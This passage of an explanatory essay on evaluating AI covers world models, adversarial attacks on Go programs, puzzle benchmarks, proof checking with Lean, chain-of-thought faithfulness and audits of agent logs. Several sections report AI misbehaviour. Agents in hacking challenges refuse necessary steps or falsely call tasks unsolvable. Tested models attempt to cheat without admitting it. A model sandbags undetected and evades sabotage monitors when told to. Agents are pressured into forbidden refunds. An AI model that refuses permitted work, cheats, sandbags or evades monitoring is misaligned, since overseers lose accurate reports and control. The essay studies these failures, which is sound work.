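and report both on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A test needs both measures, because a model that gives every game the same label would do perfectly on R and fail on D.

A transformer trained on Othello games proposed legal moves about 90% of the time. Its R was almost the same as that of a transformer that had never seen the game (0.70 compared with 0.71), and its D was lower (0.62 compared with 0.84). Learning to predict moves had not taught it to organise games by their boards. Training raised R for other types of network but lowered D. The models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, and knowing which moves were allowed was just what they had needed for predicting moves.

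The study's best-known experiment concerns planets. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, that force is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that matched the transformer's predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the masses, velocities and positions directly did recover the right law.

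This comparison puts the transformer at a slight disadvantage, because it had to infer the masses from the planets' motion. But unknown masses don't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether, since the transformer could have worked out distance from the positions in its input. More plausibly, it had found ways to predict orbits that did not involve forces. Johannes Kepler did something similar in the 17th century, when he accurately described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Neither result necessarily applies to large general-purpose models, since the networks tested were fairly small and trained on a single kind of data.

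### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Evaluators can only try the variations they think of, but an opponent trained to win may find others. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program learned to lead KataGo into building a ring of stones and then to capture the whole ring. This worked even when KataGo's search made up to ten million visits to possible positions before each move.

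The research team's Go expert learned to play the strategy without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Other programs therefore shared KataGo's weakness, and a human could exploit it. KataGo's excellent judgement of which groups are safe in ordinary games did not extend to rings, even though the rules of Go were the same. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to expose it.

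KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from the newer attacks as well, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. That attack used a larger, oblong ring and worked even with KataGo searching 16 times as hard. The shapes inside the rings vary from attack to attack, but people handle all of them easily.

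The extra training helped, since the attackers succeeded less often than they had against the original program. But a new shape should not have mattered so much if KataGo had learned to judge rings in general. It may instead have learned to recognise the rings it had seen. Someone who plays KataGo for practice will probably never meet the problem, but developers of a program that guards a computer network have to expect attackers who search for such weaknesses.

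### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made four kinds of puzzle longer by adding discs, checkers, blocks or travellers, while keeping the rules the same. They compared models that write long reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's V3. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of fundamental limits.

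A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared the same month. Its acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply objects that the models hit limits on answer length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

The disc puzzle, known as the Tower of Hanoi, shows how much the limit on length could matter. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes about ten tokens (short pieces of text) to write, the fifteen-disc solution takes over 300,000 tokens, more than many models of the time could write in one answer.

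Even without a limit, a solver that always follows the right rule but makes one mistake in a thousand moves would see its scores collapse. If one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, it solves the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disc puzzle 36% and the twelve-disc puzzle less than 2%. A graph of its scores would show a sudden breakdown at around ten discs, although it used the same method on every puzzle.

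The objection about unsolvable puzzles is the easiest to settle. In the river-crossing puzzle, missionaries and cannibals share a boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. If the boat holds two, three of each can cross but four of each cannot. Marking every answer to an impossible puzzle wrong doesn't measure the solver's ability, so those puzzles should be excluded from the results. The river puzzle also supports the point that a longer solution isn't necessarily harder to find. Three of each can cross in only 11 trips, but the solver has to search for the right sequence, whereas a simple rule gives each of the 1,023 moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi.

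These objections badly weaken the claim about fundamental limits. They do much less to weaken the findings on small and medium puzzles, where answers are short enough to write out. The collapse may also matter in practice, even if "reasoning" is the wrong name for what failed, because someone who needs a thousand correct steps in a row can't rely on a model that has learned the rule but loses track of the steps.

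The comment recommends accepting solutions in more than one form, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out. For example, a model could write a short program that prints the moves. But many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model might produce one from memory. A better variation would change the rule and keep the answer short. If discs may move only between neighbouring pegs, moving four discs from one end to the other takes 80 moves instead of 15. That is still short enough to write out in full, and a solver that recites the familiar solution will break the new rule on its first or second move.

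### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the same series as Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of small video games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of actions, but isn't told what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. There are 25 public demonstration games and 110 hidden ones, which the designers deliberately made different from the public set.

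The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a practised comparison is possible at all between people and machines here, it is because both have to learn each game by acting in it. For each completed level, the formula is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system used and h is a human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 0.50% therefore does not mean that a system finished one game in 200, because slow progress earns very little. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also needs some care. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored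 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and, on the same day, 99.9% with a different *harness*, which is ARC Prize's word for a scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results.

| Model, 2026 | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
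| Claude Opus 4.6, March | hidden | common prompt for all models | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | public | keeps reasoning, summarises history | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | hidden | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | hidden | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is good evidence that models have improved at games they have not played before. Both scores come from hidden games, where a stored list of winning moves would not have helped, and from simple set-ups in which a model carries its own notes from one turn to the next.

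It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were to GPT-6 Astra. A developer can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train a model on them, so that a hidden task is new only in its details. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that the earlier grid puzzles had become familiar in a similar way. While working on a table of digits, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, but it was not in the prompt. By September, developers had known the format of the new games for about six months. Scores on the hidden games can't show whether any developer trained a model on similar games, which would require information about the training data.

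The same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the same games, so new training does not explain the gap. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also removed the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

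Much of GPT-6 Astra's difficulty with the Standard harness was therefore in retaining what it had found out rather than in finding it out. However, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. A model that does little reasoning should have little reasoning to preserve, so condensing the history may account for more of the gain than keeping the reasoning does. ARC Prize's published figures do not separate these two effects.

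Some harnesses raise scores through built-in shortcuts that fail when the game changes. Before the release, researchers built several harnesses around three public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation tried them on others. A harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The 99.9% is harder to credit to the harness's engineers, because the Provider Adapter's memory functions are general ones that OpenAI also uses in its products. People who play the games can also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

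But a general memory function still changes the conditions of the test. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts even ARC-AGI-3 without its pictures as a different environment, and keeps all such conditions the same when comparing agents. Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared scores obtained under different conditions, setting its 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did this. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels, and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies.

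The number of actions is further evidence of how the model won. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind trial and error would have needed many more. The human median is a demanding standard because it covers only players who completed the level. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

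ARC Prize does not claim that the model has general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed mechanics and goals. The goal of each game is hidden from the player, but the level ends when the player reaches it. An open-ended problem like the dead fish in the lake has no such signal that it has been solved.

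## Checking written proofs and stated reasoning

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is right but the method is wrong, and it would incorrectly simplify 13/32 to 1/2. A second pupil copies 1/4 from her neighbour, then writes that she divided the top and bottom by 16, which is correct but isn't how she got the answer. A teacher who reads the working will notice the first pupil's mistake but will give the second pupil full marks.

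A language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action, can fail in two ways. It may contain mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer, or it may be a sound argument that had no influence on the answer. A reader who wants to rely on a proof needs to know whether its steps are correct. Predicting what a model will do requires knowing about *faithfulness*, how closely the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

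### Marking a proof instead of an answer

By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human competitors in mathematics contests that require only a numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could also write proofs, using the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Eleven models tried each problem four times. Two experienced judges marked each solution out of seven, with partial credit, so a perfect total was 42.

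The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 marks, or 30%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the eleven models got 2.0 or less. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. Some of their proofs dismissed essential steps as trivial. Others checked a pattern on a few small numbers and asserted that it always held, a method that often works when only the final answer is graded.

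Grading the proof can also work in a model's favor. One problem asked for every whole number k that makes a certain expression a whole number. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, but gave only "2" as its final answer, so a grader checking just that answer would have marked the attempt wrong. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single, clearly marked answer.

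Marking by hand is slow, so the researchers also tried three LLM judges, giving each the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marked work. The table shows average totals out of 42 for four of the models.

| Author of the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
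| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

o3-mini's marks are inflated and also hide nearly all the difference between the models. It even ranked its own proofs above DeepSeek-R1's. The judge o4-mini came closer to the human marks, though it favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41.3%. Choosing a judge from another family, as Carro and colleagues recommend, would not have been enough here, since Claude 3.7 gave o3-mini's almost worthless proofs 17.1 marks.

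These low scores are now out of date. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*. Publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, produced no fully correct solutions in a parallel test. The olympiad's president said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or say whether people had helped. By February 2026, OpenAI was trying research problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes correctness on these problems as "hard to establish without expert review".

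### Reward models that mark each step

Developers can build the marking of steps into a model's training. A *reward model* is a network that scores another model's output, and developers use its scores to train that model or to choose the best of many attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the two basic kinds of reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer:

R = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

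A process reward adds up marks for the T steps of a solution:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets full marks if only the final answer is graded, but loses a mark for an invalid step if each step is graded. When an answer is wrong, grading the steps also shows where the solution went wrong.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared the two approaches by training three series of reward models on the same solutions. The first series was trained on a mark for every step and the second on a judgement of the whole solution, both supplied by a large step-marking model. The third was trained only on whether the final answer matched the key. Each reward model then scored 500 attempts at each problem, and the highest-scoring attempt was selected.

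The models trained on step marks made the best choices, however much training data they had. Those trained on judgements of whole solutions beat those trained on answer-checking. This suggests that step marking helps both by not rewarding lucky answers and by showing the reward model which step was wrong. Lightman and colleagues concede that lucky answers may be unusually common in MATH, their set of competition problems, so the benefit of not rewarding them could be smaller elsewhere.

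*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% over answer-checking when people marked the steps. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the resulting score on MATH as 78.2%. Because that score is based on final answers, the experiment is good evidence that marking steps helps to find right answers, but weaker evidence that the chosen solutions were sound throughout.

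Marking solutions by hand takes a lot of labour, so *AutoPSV* (2024) automates it. It first trains a model on final answers to estimate, after each step, how likely a solution is to end correctly. If the estimate falls sharply, from 80% to 30% for example, it labels that step as the first error. This method can miss invalid steps that don't lower the chance of a right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4, so an accurate estimate would not fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

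### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The finished proof contains everything needed to check it, so someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need evidence about how the solver found it.

Formal proof checking works only for claims that someone can write as a formal statement, so it can't check an explanation of why the fish in a lake died. Even in mathematics, a proof that Lean's kernel accepts still needs other checks. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about an earlier OpenAI release, lists what to look for, including extra axioms, skipped steps and a formal statement that differs from the intended one. Extra axioms and skipped steps are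 easy to search for, but checking the statement takes a person who understands the problem.

For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it went unproved for centuries after Christian Goldbach raised it in 1742. If someone translating it into Lean leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the statement becomes trivial, since any such number n is 1 + (n − 1). Lean would accept a proof of this weaker statement. A reader could spot this mistake in seconds, but a modern theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them can have the same effect.

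Formalising proofs used to be so tedious that few mathematicians bothered. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly this changed in 2026. In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the work. By November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising another famous theorem. The errors were minor, but they show that peer review lets mistakes through too.

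### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Quanta Magazine counted formal proofs for about a third of the results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference.

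One of the formalised results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about it the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He was "pretty sure" that the proof was valid because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it or almost any of the other proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the text unclear and full of unexplained references to earlier work. Because Lean had checked the proof, her difficulty in following it gave little reason to doubt the theorem.

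The unformalised results did not have that protection. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

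Outside mathematicians have confirmed much less than the size of the release might suggest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

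Some proofs are hard to check because they are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less critical of the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but nobody can confirm that if it also lacks a Lean version.

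Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The model had received roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Failures on other problems don't weaken a proof that Lean has checked, but they matter a good deal for proofs that it hasn't checked. Suppose, as an illustration, that the model correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and that an imperfect check let through 3% of the 3,700 failures. The collection would then contain 111 false proofs alongside the 300 correct ones, so more than a quarter of it would be wrong.

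### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It published a written proof and a Lean proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen report that the two do not match (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026).

A model asked to translate a flawed proof into Lean may correct the error in the process. One example uses the true claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A bad proof, written for the test, factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted it, which confirmed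 the claim but gave no sign that the original argument was wrong.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one written lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives, a measure of its smoothness. The closest Lean version needs five, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the written and Lean versions differ in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

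A Lean proof can confirm a theorem without checking the paper's own proof of it. This matters to mathematicians because they read proofs to learn techniques they can use elsewhere. A lemma in the paper could be false even though the final theorem is true, and the Lean proof would not reveal the error to someone who borrowed the lemma.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case, so the result rules out a universal translator that is always faithful. But we can infer little from it about how hard one paper is to check, because experts can compare a particular statement with its translation, just as programmers routinely establish that particular programs stop.

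Five outside physicists made this kind of comparison for a later OpenAI result on whether Yang–Mills theory, a framework for describing subatomic forces, is mathematically consistent. In November, they confirmed that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. Their check supports the theorem but gives other researchers very little to learn from.

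### Whether the stated steps produced the answer

Checking a proof, whether with Lean or by a careful human marker, can show that it is correct but not how the model produced it. Similarly, a model that explains an addition by carrying the ten may have computed the sum another way internally. Researchers therefore try to set up cases where they know what influenced the answer, and see whether the model mentions that influence.

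Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in multiple-choice questions. A cue might be a remark that a professor believes the answer is D. If a model chooses B without the remark and D with it, the remark probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The measure is

F = (changed answers whose explanation describes the cue's influence) / (all answers changed by the cue)

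Chua and Evans found that when something had changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model mentioned it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without long reasoning. The other reasoning models they tested were also much more faithful than the ordinary ones. Still, DeepSeek-R1 left out what had changed its answer in about four cases in ten.

The percentage is approximate because models often vary their answers between runs, so some switches to D would have happened anyway. If 20 of 100 switches were chance, a perfectly honest model would score about 80%. The test also covers only one kind of influence, which the researchers chose because it is easy to name. A model that reports a professor's opinion may still leave out a solution it partly remembers from its training data.

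*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers, without planting cues. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also yes when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports the two answers with different lines of reasoning, at least one of them looks like a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. Models with long reasoning did better in the study but were not entirely faithful. The method is useful because it works on ordinary questions, but it can't detect a model that consistently misreports how it reached its answers.

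Another approach is to alter the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need that half. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the answer, the answer depended on something in the exact wording that a reader would miss. Results from inserted mistakes are harder to interpret, because a model that keeps its answer may have ignored the text or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

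When the task allows it, engineers can guarantee that the stated steps produce the answer by having the model translate its reasoning into symbols and a separate program compute the answer from them. *Lie to Me* notes that this does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where such a translation is not feasible.

### How much a chain of thought reveals

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A developer who wants to catch sabotage can work with an incomplete account of the model's reasoning, as long as the text reads differently when the model is misbehaving. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out the facts that matter most.

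The less a model's chain of thought reveals about sabotage, the less reassuring it is when a monitor reading it raises no alarm. Suppose a model sabotages 10% of its runs, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 5% of honest ones. When the monitor raises no alarm, the probability of sabotage falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If the monitor instead catches only half of the sabotaged runs, with the same false alarm rate, the probability falls only to about 5.5%.

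The newest measurements show a decline in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding lower monitorability at most output lengths.

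Fewer incriminating remarks could mean that the model has less to hide, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Tests in which evaluators instruct the model to misbehave are therefore more informative, because the evaluators know there is something to find. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately without being detected, it was able to do so. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. These tests show what the model can do when instructed, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

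OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible if the model does its difficult reasoning in the text, because a model that has to work through a long problem in writing can't easily leave the work out. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a network can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because later models might extend the technique until their reasoning is unreadable.

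Training pressure can also make a chain of thought less informative. Chua and Evans found some evidence that using reward models lowers faithfulness. For agents, evaluators can at least compare what the model wrote with what it did. OpenAI similarly concludes from its results for Astra that auditors need to develop techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

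## Reading agents' records to check whether a score is valid

An agent that repairs a faulty program may have worked out the cause, or it may have copied the fix from a later version of the program. The agent's execution record can usually show which happened, because it includes the commands the agent ran even if its written reasoning leaves out the copying. In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

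### How an audit works

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for auditing execution records, and Kirgis and colleagues give four largely similar principles. The auditor first decides what to validate, because this determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases should worry mainly about missed cases, because deletions are rare enough that they can check every alarm by hand. Someone who claims that agents succeed more often when they write their own tests also has to worry about false alarms, because missed cases and false alarms would both distort the comparison.

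The auditor then checks that the record is complete. It should include all the rules the agent received, which may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer, because nobody can judge whether the agent broke the rules without seeing them. It should also include the grader's input and how it reached its decision.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the next steps with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the records. In several, the agent had refused to take a necessary step, calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "not able" found a few more refusals but missed many that used other wording.

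The researchers therefore wrote a *rubric*, instructions for sorting records into categories, and gave it to an LLM judge. The judge sorted agents by whether they tried in earnest, refused at first but then made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout. It sometimes began solving the hacking challenge instead of grading the record, so the researchers had to define its task more clearly. They also recommend making a judge cite the passage it relies on, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the record.

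People check the judge's accuracy by labeling a sample of records themselves and comparing their labels with the judge's. *Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the judge flags. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, 99.0% of its labels for refusals matched the researcher's.

That figure probably slightly overstates how well the final rubric works. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the challenge was unsolvable. They widened the definition of avoidance to include this, then compared the judge with the same labelled records again. The change was sensible, but a rubric adjusted to fit one set of records tends to do better on that set than on new ones. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on *held-out* records, which played no part in refining the rubric. For anything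 more subjective than a refusal, Dubois and colleagues want several people to label the records, ideally without seeing the judge's answers.

Finally, the auditor relates the labels to the outcomes. If agents took a shortcut only in runs that failed anyway, the shortcut can't have inflated the score. Otherwise the auditor can calculate a risk ratio:

RR = P(success | behaviour present) / P(success | behaviour absent)

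If agents succeed in 60% of the runs where they write tests and 40% of the runs where they don't, the ratio of the two success rates is 1.5. Agents may write tests mostly on easier tasks, so this ratio doesn't establish that writing tests helps. Kirgis and colleagues recommend adjusting for the task and the model, and making causal claims only after an experiment. With a suitable rubric, the same procedure can score how well a research agent handles evidence.

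### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to look up and change bookings while following a written policy. The researchers had records from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones, because tasks of the second kind are probably flawed.

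They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. For example, one key required the agent to make a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Eight tasks gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

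When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks from the 50-task benchmark, the average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents almost never passed the faulty tasks in all five attempts. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 equals 10, which leaves 0.4 of a task for the faulty 25, a pass^5 of less than 2%.

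This is good evidence that 20.8% was too low, but 40.0% isn't a corrected score for the same test, because removing tasks also changes the mix. In 13 of the remaining 25 tasks, for instance, the customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids, and that proportion may have been different in the full set. If someone repaired the 25 faulty tasks and the agents reached a pass^5 of 20% on them, the average for all 50 would be 30%.

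The search for faults also covered only the agent's failures, because the rubric required the judge to stop if the agent had passed. The judge therefore couldn't find tasks on which the grader accepted a wrong action. An audit that examines only failures is much more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

The LLM judges found most of the faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which 23 were faulty according to the researchers' review, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were faulty. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. A judge's precision on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its precision on another, because precision depends on the share of tasks that are faulty. If only five of 50 tasks were faulty, GPT-5's error rates would produce about five correct flags and 22 false ones.

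The human labels are also open to doubt. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them, compared with about 25 expected from guessing. Kirgis and colleagues also checked each task by hand only after the judges had produced a first set of labels, which may have increased the agreement between people and judges.

The records also showed differences between agents with similar scores. For the 13 tasks with persistent customers, the researchers had a judge count how often the customer talked the agent into a forbidden refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The pass^5 scores don't reflect this difference because wrongly refusing a refund counts the same as wrongly granting one. Both models are older, and with only 13 tasks the exact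 ratio is uncertain. An airline would still want to know about the difference, because customers who learn that an agent gives in to pressure will apply more of it.

### Scores that were too high

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old records for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. They distinguish finding the answer somewhere off limits from grader gaming, their term for reward hacking.

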